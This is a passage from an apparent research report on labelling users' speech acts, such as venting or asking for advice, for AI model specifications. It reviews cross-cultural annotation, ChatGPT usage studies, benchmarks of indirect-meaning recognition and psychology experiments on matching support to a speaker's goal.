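The same words should get a different label in each community, even though the acts are equally common in both. Two annotators from A could show excellent agreement that nearly all of B's 150 bare complaints were venting, and be wrong about 90 of them.

Annotators therefore need to know the habits of the people whose messages they label, and speaking the language may not be enough. The guidelines can keep one definition of each act but should give examples from each community, including some that would mislead an outsider. Translating everything into English first would be a mistake, because a translator has to drop or replace many of the cues, such as Japanese verb forms. A developer should also report annotator agreement for each language and check a sample of labels against what senders say they wanted.

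The specification needs only one rule for each act in this case, since the acts and the right replies are the same. The evidence that the assistant requires before applying the rule has to vary. The rule should tell the assistant to rely on a user's earlier messages rather than guess their nationality from their language or name, because people vary so much within a country. If a user has already used a complaint to get help in this conversation, their next complaint is more likely to be a request too. With a new user, the assistant can briefly offer help and let them decide.

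### When the category differs

The harder case is when the people using the assistant do not make the distinction behind the labels. In some communities, telling someone about a trouble and asking for help with it may be a single act that calls for both sympathy and a suggestion. Annotators who had to label such a message as either "venting" or "seeking advice" would then be recording a choice that the sender had not made.

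Hidden cues and a foreign category both cause low agreement between annotators, so a developer can't identify the cause from low agreement alone. It helps to ask senders which reply they wanted. If they answer easily but annotators can't tell from the messages, the cues are hidden. If many senders answer "both" or find the question strange, the category is foreign to them. The interviewer should use the senders' own terms, since people may choose between two options just to be obliging, even when the options mean little to them.

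Wierzbicka's proposal to define acts in simple words that translate easily suggests a way to write the labels. "Venting" might be defined as "Something bad happened to me. I feel something bad because of it. I want you to know this. I don't want you to do anything about it." Seeking advice would share the first three sentences and end with "I want you to say what I can do." Annotators could judge each sentence separately, and a message that combined sympathy and advice in one act would get a different final sentence. But even "I want" assumes that the speaker has a definite wish, an assumption that Rosaldo questioned.

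A specification could then attach its rules to these components. If the user feels bad about something, the assistant acknowledges it, and if the user wants to know what to do, the assistant suggests what they could do. The same two rules could produce different replies to a Russian speaker and an American, without a separate entry for each country. Local reviewers would still have to check whether "acknowledge" means a sentence of sympathy, a practical offer or a tactful change of subject. They would also need to check OpenAI's default assumption that users have much the same goals as an average, reasonable person, because what people can reasonably expect from a listener depends partly on their culture.

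## What records of chatbot use show about users' purposes

Unlike questionnaires, records of real conversations might show how often people complain to an assistant without asking for anything. Two recent studies sort messages to ChatGPT into categories close to speech acts, but their results look hard to reconcile. More than 10% of messages in one study make no request, while only about 2% in the other are purely social.

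### Asking, Doing and Expressing

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on OpenAI's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, but none of them read the messages. Software removed personal details, and GPT-5 mini then labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

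| Label | What the model looked for | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The user seeks information or advice in order to be better informed or make better decisions | "What's the difference between correlation and causation?" |
| Doing | The user requests that ChatGPT perform a task | "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" |
| Expressing | The user asks for neither information nor a task | None |

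Asking and Doing divide up what Searle called directives. Expressing covers everything else, so it is much broader than his expressives. It includes "Thanks" and probably the message about the rewritten report, whether its sender is venting or sharing news.

The name "Expressing" suggests something narrower than the negative definition in the classifier prompt. Elsewhere in their paper, Chatterji and colleagues describe Expressing as conveying views or feelings, but the prompt leaves this out, as does the copy in cipherself's *openai classifier prompts*. OpenAI (2026) repeated the negative definition in a February report, while its web page *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, mentions views or feelings. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* takes the figures to show that most people do not use ChatGPT "to simply vent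 or reflect". That may well be true, but nobody has shown that the rest are venting or reflecting.

| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | About 46% | About 46% | Just under 8% |
| Late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |
| Whole period | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Whole period, work-related only | 35% | 56% | 9% |

Between June 2024 and June 2025, ChatGPT's consumer traffic grew from 451 million messages a day to 2.6 billion, and messages without a request grew from an estimated 35 million a day to about 360 million. Even if few of these messages are complaints, a rule for answering complaints would apply very often.

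The study gives only a rough idea of how many Expressing messages are personal. A separate classifier sorted messages by topic and put 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. If all of those were Expressing, they would make up about a sixth of that class. But some complaints will be under other topics, and some messages about relationships ask for advice, so the share of venting could be higher or lower.

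Under the prompt, the model must also choose Doing whenever a message includes a request for output. If someone complains about a manager and then asks for a draft email in the same message, the figures count only the request, although a specification would still need to cover the complaint.

### How purpose and topic overlap

Chatterji and colleagues found that act labels and task labels are related but not redundant, because people writing about the same topic can want different kinds of things. Asking is more common in practical guidance and information-seeking, and Doing is more common in writing and multimedia. But a message about a sports injury might ask how to recover or request a printable training plan. Among work-related messages seeking technical help, Asking and Doing are equally common, so knowing that a message is technical doesn't help predict which of the two it is.

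The setting is a better clue to users' purposes. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to request a task or piece of work when using ChatGPT for their jobs as when using it for other things. Outside work, Asking is still the largest class.

This weakly supports using both topic and purpose labels. It shows that purpose varies within a topic, but a developer would also need to know that the preferred reply varies with purpose. Some entries in the topic list, such as "How-To Advice" and "Greetings and Chitchat", already describe what the user is doing.

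Its largest writing category, "Edit or Critique Provided Text", covers both "Fix the grammar in my report" and "Is my report any good?" The category doesn't separate users who want a better report from users who want a verdict, which is the distinction that matters most for honest feedback.

Combining the topic with the purpose label might separate the two, since the first message is Doing and the second is Asking, but it would not do so reliably. "Write a critique of my report" would count as Doing because it requests a piece of output, although the user wants an evaluation. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* describes the opposite problem. Its author tried the message "Could you tell me how this email should look more professional?" and got the label Asking, but thought the user wanted the email improved. Asking would therefore include some indirect requests for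 editing as well as requests for a verdict.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Chatterji and colleagues concede that their categories concern users' intentions and that "we never directly observe the ground truth". They checked the model's labels against people's labels for conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and report that the two correlate highly. But people's labels are also guesses about what users intended, so the correlation shows only that the model labels conversations much as people do.

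According to Thoughtful Technologist, the check used 149 conversations, and the human annotators' chance-corrected agreement on topic was 0.46. The post gives no such figure for Asking, Doing and Expressing. If Expressing were as common in WildChat as in the main sample, the check would include only about 16 such messages, too few to show whether the model can recognise the rarest class, let alone tell a complaint from a hint.

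### Two thousand shared prompts

The other study applies speech act theory directly. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, coded 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through the share function. Their scheme first divides prompts into directives and phatic prompts, which are social moves such as greetings, thanks and goodbyes. It then codes three features of each directive:

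- whether the form is direct, as in "Translate the song" or "Who wrote this song?", or indirect, as in "I need this song translated"
- whether a request for a task names the action or leaves it implicit, as in "Here's the song"
- whether the prompt contains a politeness marker such as "please".

| Feature | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Directives, as a share of all prompts | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Phatic prompts, as a share of all prompts | 2.3% | 1.6% |
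| Indirect form, as a share of directives | 34.3% | 41.7% |
| Action left implicit, as a share of task requests | 37.1% | 52.0% |
| Politeness marker, as a share of directives | 16.2% | 10.9% |

The biggest change is a rise of 14.9 percentage points in requests that leave the action implicit. Šekrst and Karlić attribute part of it to follow-up messages, such as "Do the same for the rest", which can rely on the earlier conversation. But follow-ups were already common in 2023, and if their share of task requests had stayed the same, the rise would still have been about 14 points. Among opening messages alone, the rise was 12.2 points.

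They conclude that users have learned to trust the system to work out what they want. They also acknowledge that the explanation may instead be that ChatGPT had different users in 2025 than in 2023. In a preliminary look at forums where people discuss how to write prompts, they found the opposite pattern, with more explicit requests.

An implicit request can still be clear. If someone has just had one paragraph translated and types "to English" under the next, the verb is missing but the meaning is clear. Fragments like this and pasted text with no instruction rose from 80 prompts to 164, which more than accounts for the overall growth in indirect forms, while questions like "Can you translate this song?" fell from 83 to 51. This doesn't show that people are hinting more. They seem to be getting briefer, which fits the prediction from politeness theory that people have little reason to soften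 a request to a machine.

People first labelled a set of prompts by hand to fix the criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 then labelled the whole collection, GPT-5.5 made a second pass, and the researchers checked every label and corrected those they thought wrong. They didn't calculate agreement between annotators because, they said, they are trained linguists using established categories and had settled early disagreements by discussion. This is not very reassuring, since experienced coders in other projects have disagreed about equally established categories. Someone checking a suggested label may also accept it in a doubtful case where they would have chosen a different one on their own. This risk is small when identifying "please" but larger when deciding whether a statement is a request.

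### Why one study finds 11% and the other 2%

Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The table shows how each scheme would probably treat some messages about the report.

| Message | Chatterji and colleagues | Šekrst and Karlić |
|---|---|---|
| "My manager rewrote my whole report again. I spent two weeks on it." | Expressing | Phatic, or a directive in the form of a statement |
| The same, with "What should I say to her tomorrow?" | Asking | Directive |
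| The same, with "Write her an email about it" | Doing | Directive |
| "Here is my report", followed by the text | Depends on the conversation | Directive with the action left implicit |
| "Thanks, that helps" | Expressing | Phatic |

The first row matters most. Chatterji and colleagues have a class for messages that contain no request. Šekrst and Karlić assume that people design every prompt to get a response, so they treat every prompt except social moves as partly directive. A complaint is not much like a social move such as "Hello", so a coder using their scheme could easily classify it as an indirect request.

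Šekrst and Karlić counted 195 prompts in the 2025 sample as directives in the form of a statement. If half of these only told the chatbot something, adding them to the 16 phatic prompts would bring the share of prompts without a request to about 11%, close to the figure in the larger study. Nobody has done this count, but it is possible because Šekrst and Karlić have published their annotated prompts.

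The samples also differ. People choose which conversations to share, and they may be less willing to publish conversations about personal troubles than ones with clever answers. Chatterji and colleagues sampled at random, but excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of training, were logged out or gave their age as under 18. If people tend to delete their most personal conversations, even 11% could be too low.

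The models were also given different input. Chatterji and colleagues gave theirs the preceding conversation as context. Šekrst and Karlić's published sample instructions contain a numbered list of prompts with no place for earlier messages, although more than half the prompts were follow-ups. Without context, "The blue one was nicer" might look like a remark or a request to change something. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, since 16 phatic prompts in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 2.6%.

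### Emotional support and companionship

Estimates of emotional use vary even more. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of use, and games and role play at 0.4%. They contrast these figures with a 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders drew his examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People probably write about unusual conversations with a chatbot more often than about routine tasks such as correcting a spreadsheet, so the logs are the better guide to how common each use is.

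Some researchers collect complete chat histories from users instead of relying on a company. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (a different study with the same main title), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They used the labels Asking, Doing and Expressing, but applied them to whole conversations and defined Expressing more narrowly, as reflection or emotional communication. Expressing was still a small share, though it rose gradually in all four countries and was highest in Brazil.

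The researchers also used software to group the conversations by similarity, without a fixed list of topics. A group about self-reflection and emotions contained 5.7% of the Brazilian conversations, and no such group reached the top 15 in the other countries. The software divided the Brazilian data into 36 groups and each other country's data into 45 to 53. Fewer groups tend to be larger, so the method may explain part of this difference. The participants were crowdworkers, and the researchers do not present them as typical of their countries.

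Changing the definition and the unit may also have affected the trend. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that Doing rose in India and Nigeria, from under 20% in early 2023 to between 30% and 35% by late 2025. They describe this as matching the global pattern, but Chatterji and colleagues found that Doing fell by about 11 percentage points in a year. The periods and users also differ, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite trends. A developer who wants to track purposes over time would have to keep the definitions fixed.

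The share of messages sent for a purpose can also differ from the share of people who use a chatbot for it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study by Fang and colleagues of 82 American adults, in which heavier users had a larger share of reflective conversations. If that holds more widely, a modest number of people could account for much of the emotional use, and a poor rule for venting would affect the same people repeatedly.

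Labels for rare uses are hard to validate. For its study of how people turn to Claude for support and companionship, Anthropic refined its definitions on WildChat until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels, then sampled about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. High raw agreement is easy to reach when a label is rare. WildChat may also contain few examples of these uses, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that it overrepresents programming by a factor of four to seven.

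### Whether users got the reply they wanted

Chatterji and colleagues also tried to measure satisfaction. They used GPT-5 to rate each exchange good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message, if there was one. By July 2025, good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones. The self-expression topic, which includes greetings, personal reflection and role play, had the highest ratio, above seven. But when they grouped messages by purpose, Asking was rated higher than Expressing. The self-expression topic and the Expressing label therefore cover different messages, despite their similar names.

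A friendly next message is weak evidence of a good reply, particularly in small talk, where people are friendly anyway. If a user gets the sympathy they wanted and closes the window, the exchange counts as unknown. Human annotators also find satisfaction hard to judge. Thoughtful Technologist reports their agreement as 0.13, barely above chance.

Judging whether the chatbot did what the user came for is not much easier. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the two researchers agreed on only 62% of their labels for whether a conversation was completed (kappa 0.25), and they differed mostly over conversations with no concrete task. A complaint that asks for nothing has no concrete task either, so "completed" has no obvious meaning for it.

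Even a reliable measure of satisfaction would cover only the reply the user received. Logs seldom show how the same person would have reacted to sympathy instead of advice, and a user who is content with one might have much preferred the other.

The overall shares are also a poor guide to what people want when they send a bare complaint. Nearly nine in ten messages to ChatGPT contain a request, but many of those requests are about things like recipes, homework and code. Neither Chatterji and colleagues nor Šekrst and Karlić can say how many people who send a bare complaint want advice, because both studied the messages without asking the senders.

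## Tests of whether language models recognise indirect purposes

Chat logs don't record what a sender wanted, so test designers invent situations, and they or a panel of readers decide what the speaker means before any model is tested. If models pass such tests easily, speech act labels might seem unnecessary.

Whether language models recognise indirect purposes depends on which ability a test measures. Given the message about the rewritten report, a model might name the act when asked, by picking "venting" from a list. Without being prompted to name the act, it might write a reply that suits someone who is venting. Or it might notice that the act is unclear and ask the user about it. Most tests measure only naming, although an assistant mainly needs the other two abilities.

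### One question in many situations

In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question fixed and varied the situation around it. They began with 300 everyday questions and 23 labels for what a speaker might be doing, taken from four of Searle's five classes. They left out declarations, which people rarely make by asking a question. They then used GPT-4o to generate situations in which someone would use each question to perform a given act. For example, a stern father who asks "Have you done your homework?" while his daughter is gaming is scolding her, but a panicked student who asks her classmates the same thing is letting them know that she hasn't done hers.

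The model reads the question and the situation, then picks one of five possible meanings. In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The options are a request to close the window, an offer to turn on the heater, advice to put on a jacket, a reproach for cruelty and a plain question about the host's comfort. The request is the natural choice. The speech act categories shape the items but don't appear in the answers, so the model never has to use the word "request".

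Five people answered each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the same meaning. That meaning became the correct answer, even if GPT-4o had intended another. From the 819 remaining items, the researchers picked 400 hard ones. On these, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, while people averaged 88%.

The gap is probably smaller in ordinary conversation. The researchers chose the hard items partly because models and people disagreed on them, or because people had rejected GPT-4o's intended meaning. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set. The human average is also inflated, because the researchers had discarded items on which annotators disagreed. If the average comes from those same annotators, it could not have fallen below 80%.

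The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, whether they need help. People interpreted this as an offer, but a model interpreted it as a jibe about the younger one's weakness. In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks the child to turn the volume down. People took this as a request, but a model took it as an apology. Both times the model read more into the situation than people did. An assistant with this tendency might mistake a message meant only as news for a plea for help.

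### The same Korean sentence with two purposes

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, also vary the situation, but ask the model to name the speech act. Their 240 items form pairs that share a sentence. In one pair, the sentence is "It's nice outside." In the first item, a husband says it to provide information after his wife asks about the weather. In the second, a wife says it to her husband, who has spent the day on the sofa, to suggest that they go out.

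Each item offers four speech acts. One is correct, one would be correct if a direct sentence were meant indirectly or an indirect one directly, and two are random. A model that took every sentence literally would score only 50%, because it would get all the direct items right and all the indirect ones wrong. GPT-4 leaned towards literal readings, scoring 85% on direct items and 58% on indirect ones. Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on indirect items (75%) than on direct ones (69%). Overall, Opus scored 72%, GPT-4 71% and 52 Korean adults 78%. The models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

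One item shows the risk of letting researchers set the answers themselves. A member of staff tells customers queuing outside a restaurant, "It's sold out." The official answer is that the staff member is suggesting they go elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models chose "providing information". Since nobody chose the official answer, the fault is more likely to lie with that answer than with the respondents. The sentence plausibly does both, but the format allows only one choice. By contrast, 51 of the 52 people heard a request when a speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said, "It's too cold."

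### Scores from 2026

Newer models do much better at naming indirect purposes. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models in English and Chinese on several kinds of implied meaning, including indirect speech. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) paired indirect requests in English and Korean with pictures of the situation. Both tests are multiple choice.

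| Test | Model | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, indirect speech | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 100% (Chinese) |
| Cao and colleagues, indirect speech | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 98% (Chinese) |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 3 | 93% | 88% (Korean) |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 78% (Korean) |

Cao and colleagues got these results with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Judging by the percentages, only about 20 items per language concerned indirect speech. The English items come from a collection published in 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. However, the models scored highly on the Chinese versions, which are new adaptations, so exposure in training is a less likely explanation for the results.

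Cao and colleagues tested humour, irony and implied meaning using longer conversations from television comedies, and every model did worse on these than on the short written items. Gemini 3.5 Flash still beat native English speakers on all three, including by 95% to 85% on irony. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65% on implied meaning in English, compared with 79% for native speakers. These conversations did not test indirect requests.

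Kim and colleagues grade requests by directness, using the scale from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project. In English, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 together averaged 93% on conventional requests such as "Can you open the window?" and 100% on strong hints such as "I wish we had some fresh air." They averaged 70% on mild hints such as "The air feels stuffy", the level closest to the message about the report.

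In this test, however, every correct answer is some kind of request, so "The air feels stuffy" is never just a remark about the air. A model that treated every remark as a request would do well, but it would also give tips to people who only want to vent. The pictures also matter less than the design suggests. When the researchers replaced them with unrelated ones, Gemini 3 still answered 80% of the English items correctly.

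Models have more trouble with indirect replies that contain no words. In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) found that o3 understood 96% of indirect replies in words but 73% of those that consisted only of silence, an emoji or a gesture. People understood 99% and 91%, respectively. A user who dislikes an assistant's advice may well reply with just "..." or an eye-roll emoji, so the assistant could miss the best evidence that it has misread them.

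### From naming an act to acting on it

A model that can pick the right meaning from a list may still not act on it. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested this with email assistants in *Lost in the Request*, rewriting each request in several styles while keeping the task and the correct outcome the same. The indirect versions used a hint, a stated need, a doubt or an observation. Another model checked that each version still made the same request, and two of the researchers agreed completely on this for a sample of 120.

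The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. The last three columns give the change in percentage points.

| Task | Success with original wording | Direct rewrite | Indirect rewrite | Formal rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from an email archive | 92.8% | +0.3 | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| Using tools over several turns (ToolTalk) | 52.7% | −2.0 | −22.4 | −13.9 |
| Carrying out office email tasks (WorkBench) | 90.7% | −2.6 | −10.7 | −12.2 |

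Indirect wording hurt the assistant's performance far more when it had to act than when it only had to answer. The assistant mostly failed by leaving out required actions, and its rate of wrong actions did not change significantly. Two other models also scored lower on ToolTalk with indirect wording, GPT-5.4-mini by 20 points and Kimi-K2.6 by 14.

These losses don't prove that the assistant missed the purpose. Some hints may have made it cautious about sending an email on someone's behalf, which is sensible, but stopping to ask would count as a failure under this scoring. Formal wording also lowered performance, though it usually states the request openly. The researchers point out that hints and formal wording both tend to move the main verb of the request out of its usual place or remove it. The assistant's performance may therefore depend on how prominent a request is as well as on whether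 it can recognise one.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) compares what a model registers with what it does, using pairs of messages close to this proposal's "sharing" and "seeking evaluation". In each pair, the user ends with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one version, the user has just said they are proud of it and wants recognition. In the other, they have just said they want blunt criticism, so they are seeking an evaluation.

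Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's internal activity just before the model replies. In six small open models, the probe told the two purposes apart perfectly, even for phrasings that were not in its training data. A classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. When the user implied the purpose, for instance by saying the object was a birthday present or was going in a portfolio, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time.

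The replies were less consistent. When users wanted recognition, three of the six models withheld unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. An explicit instruction corrected much of this. Artificially strengthening the relevant internal signal also helped, raising one model's rate from 65% to 98%, but at that strength the signal could override a user's explicit request.

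The experiment is limited because its messages come from templates and Kwon counts even a friendly offer of feedback as a failure, although many users wouldn't mind one. A probe can also find information that a model makes little use of. Still, the results distinguish failing to recognise the user's purpose from recognising it and offering feedback anyway. A label could supply the purpose in the first case, but in the second the model needs instructions on what to do differently.

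### Adding the speech act to the prompt

In *An Open-Source Web-Based Tool for Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models*, Inyama (2025) used a classifier to label the speech act in a user's message and instructed the chatbot to consider that label when replying. Five open models answered two messages about each of two documents, with and without the label. Inyama scored the replies on ten measures, most of which assessed how closely the replies resembled the source document.

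The label helped in seven of the 18 comparisons with results and hurt in nine, and two were ties. The detailed tallies don't support the neat division in the summary of results, where larger models such as Llama 2 13B came closer to the documents with the label and smaller ones gave mixed or worse results. Llama 2 13B did better without the label in three of its four comparisons, and Mistral did better with it in three of four.

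Resemblance to the document is also a poor measure of replies to some of these messages. Two of the four were "That's great, thanks for helping" and "Brilliant, that sounds amazing." A good reply to thanks is a few friendly words, which do not resemble an article on child health. A label that correctly identified a message as thanks could therefore improve the reply but lower its score. Because the experiment used so few messages and old models, it does not settle whether labels are useful.

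### When the purpose is unclear

None of these tests measures whether a model notices that a purpose is unclear. Arai and Ren removed the items on which their readers disagreed, and the other multiple-choice tests also treat only one answer as correct.

In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) kept the difficult cases. They wrote 300 scenes that end in an ambiguous remark, and three annotators chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. In one scene, someone whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me." The annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy. Agreement was very low, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the type of remark. Models matched the official answer only 25% of the time, but in a scene like this one, a model that chose joy would be marked wrong despite agreeing with an annotator. The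 test also covers emotions rather than purposes.

Accuracy can't reveal whether a model knows that it is guessing. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 people who send the same complaint are venting and 400 want advice. One model might say that each sender is certainly venting, and another that there is a 60% chance. Both name "venting" every time, so both score 60%. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, separates them:

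- Certain model: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40
- Uncertain model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Lower scores are better, and only the second model has a reason to consider asking for clarification. A fair test would use the senders' own accounts of what they meant as the correct answers. It would also include clear messages, since an assistant that always asked for clarification would seem perceptive if tested only on unclear ones.

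### Whether good recognition makes labels unnecessary

If capable models can recognise indirect purposes themselves, that is a fairly strong argument against using a classifier to label live messages. Experiments with prompts suggest that extra guidance helps less as models improve. When Arai and Ren told models to read speakers charitably, avoid overinterpreting or reason through the context, GPT-5 nano's score rose from 41% to as much as 73% and GPT-5 mini's from 71% to 81%, while larger models' scores barely changed.

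The argument doesn't apply to a specification's rules. A model that knows a user is venting about their manager still has to decide whether to mention a deadline for formal complaints and whether to agree that the manager behaved badly. Good recognition even makes it more practical to index rules by speech act, because a rule about venting is useful only if the model can tell when a user is venting.

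Kwon's results suggest that small models, at least, don't reliably learn suitable responses from human conversation, even if they learn to recognise acts that way, so written rules for responses may still be useful. Several of the models had learned to offer feedback to people who didn't want it. Size alone did not prevent this. A 32-billion-parameter model withheld unwanted feedback 78% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter model from another company did so 88% of the time. Leading commercial models may behave differently, and researchers could check their replies without access to their internal activity.

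A better experiment would compare four versions of one assistant: one with the act label, one with a written rule for each act, one with both, and one with neither. Inyama tried a label without a rule, and Kwon tried an instruction without a label. If the rule alone worked as well as the combination, developers could put act labels in the specification and leave them out of the prompt.

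## Experiments on fitting the response to the user's purpose

Psychologists studied how to answer people's complaints long before chatbots existed. Many of their experiments test whether the best reply to someone with a problem depends on what that person wants from the conversation, an idea that act labels rely on.

### Matching the reply to the speaker's goal

In 1990 the psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed what became known as optimal matching theory. As *When support is needed* summarises it, support helps more the better its type matches the type the person needs. Some people make the need clear by asking a question, while with others the listener has to infer it from what they disclose, as with the message about the rewritten report.

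Horowitz (2001), in *The way to console may depend on the goal*, tested a similar idea in three experiments.

- In the first, 34 students described a problem and 51 others reacted. The kind of reaction varied with the kind of problem.
- The second, with 302 participants, placed short descriptions of problems in a frame suggesting that the speaker had one goal or another. The reactions varied with the frame.
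- In the third, 40 speakers described either a problem that called for action or one that was mainly distressing. Each had a partner whom the researchers had told to respond with either practical help or compassion. Speakers were more satisfied when the response matched the goal.

The first two experiments concern what listeners offer, and only the third concerns what speakers like. In the first two, listeners responded to both the kind of problem, which is a little like a topic label, and the frame, which is more like an act label. In the third, the researchers assigned the responses, so the result can't be due to kinder listeners choosing better ones. But the listeners didn't have to work out what anyone wanted, so the experiment shows the benefit of a match, not how often people would achieve one by themselves.

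Horowitz, Wilson and colleagues, in *How Interpersonal Motives Clarify the Meaning of Interpersonal Behavior*, explain why a listener may guess wrong. People whose problem makes them feel rejected or alone may want compassion, while those who feel powerless or incompetent may want tactful advice that restores a sense of control. Someone whose report has been rewritten could easily feel both rejected and incompetent, and an annotator who correctly identified the problem as work-related would still not know which feeling was stronger.

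### Unwanted advice and unwanted sympathy

If an assistant holds back advice whenever someone seems to be venting, it will sometimes give only sympathy to people who wanted help. *Support matching and satisfaction in an online breast cancer support community* (2014) suggests that this can be a worse mistake than giving advice to someone who wanted sympathy. Users who sought information expressed less satisfaction when they received emotional support instead, while users who sought emotional support were equally satisfied with either. The same may not hold for someone venting about a quarrel with a manager, since people with cancer have urgent practical questions and may also see information from a fellow patient as a sign of care.

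Advice can hurt. Horowitz and colleagues cite studies of bereaved and chronically ill people whose well-meaning friends gave them unwanted advice. In one example, someone tells a parent whose child has died to feel lucky that they can still have other children. That remark also dismisses the loss, so the example is weak evidence about the harm done by an ordinary practical tip.

Research on couples gives conflicting answers about whether too much support is harmful. *Too much of a good thing* examined the first five years of marriage and found that excessive support was a greater risk to marital satisfaction than insufficient support. Too much informational support, which includes advice, was at least as damaging as too little. In *Disappointment's sting is greater than help's balm*, 44 couples in one study and 38 in another reported each day for 21 days how much support they wanted and received.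 Too little was harmful, but too much had a minimal effect. Perhaps people barely notice an unnecessary tip on a given day but grow tired of such tips over several years, which would matter for an assistant that someone uses daily. This evidence is observational, though, and unhappy spouses may be quicker to find help excessive.

People may also resent advice less when it comes from a machine. Horowitz and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Shechtman in which participants exchanged messages about which objects would help them survive in a desert. The replies came from a script, and some were bossy, such as "Put it higher." Among participants who thought their partner was human, assertive people who got bossy replies expressed more than six times as much hostility as any other group. Participants who thought they were dealing with a computer program rarely made hostile comments. Today's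 chatbots seem much more like people than that program did, so the difference may have shrunk, but people may still find unwanted advice from an assistant more annoying than insulting.

### Replies that do more than one thing

If an assistant can't tell whether someone wants comfort or help, it can offer both. *Sense or sensibility?* (2017) suggests that people would usually accept this. In one experiment, 276 people imagined telling a friend about a situation that involved anger, sadness, worry, regret or just feeling bad. They rated four replies: comfort alone, a new perspective alone, and both together in either order. They preferred all three replies that included comfort to the new perspective alone. People who imagined being angry or sad strongly disliked the new perspective alone, but those who imagined worry or regret did not. A second experiment with different materials gave the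 same results.

The emotion in a message may therefore be as informative as the act. An angry complaint about a manager would call for comfort before a different view of the manager's behaviour, even if the writer also wanted advice. But when the researchers also asked 280 people to recall real conversations, the emotion made no detectable difference to which kinds of support people found beneficial. The researchers suggest that the real events varied too much to reveal a difference. In those conversations, comfort was the strongest predictor of benefit, followed by a new perspective. Having vented did not predict benefit by itself, so the reply seems to matter more than the chance to vent.

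Human supporters sometimes combine approaches too. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, examined 13,767 replies in ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations labelled with eight strategies, such as asking questions, affirming and making suggestions. Of these replies, 2,525 (18%) used more than one strategy, and one used seven. This shows that mixing is fairly common, but not whether it works better. A dataset with only one label per reply would therefore leave out part of what many replies do.

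Offering comfort and then advice can become formulaic. In Yang, Li and colleagues' *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), eight experienced counsellors each played a difficult client in conversations with three Chinese-language support systems. In interviews, they complained that many systems gave advice after only brief empathy, without first exploring the person's feelings or how the problem had arisen. By that standard, a good reply to the message about the report might offer a sentence of sympathy and ask what the manager had changed, and leave any plan for later. But the counsellors were playing people who resist help, and someone with an ordinary complaint might welcome a suggestion straight away.

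### GPT-5.6's replies to venting and requests for advice

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked at how a recent model responds to venting and to requests for advice. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from r/vent and r/Venting and the rest from r/advice and r/needadvice. They excluded posts that contained "vent", "venting", "advice" or "advise", so the model could not rely on those words.

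The labels have an advantage over most annotations because they come from the writers' own choice of forum. They are still imperfect, since people may vent on an advice forum, and writing for strangers on Reddit differs from writing to an assistant.

GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once without a persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored nearly 9,000 replies on three kinds of behaviour. These are illustrated here with the message about the report:

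- Soothing comforts the user, as in "It makes sense that you're frustrated after two weeks of work."
- Reframing offers another way to see the situation, as in "Could she have been under pressure from her own boss?"
- Endorsing agrees with the user's account of causes or blame, as in "She clearly doesn't respect you."

Each score combined three narrower features. The judges first decided whether each feature was present and, if it was, rated its strength from 1 to 4.

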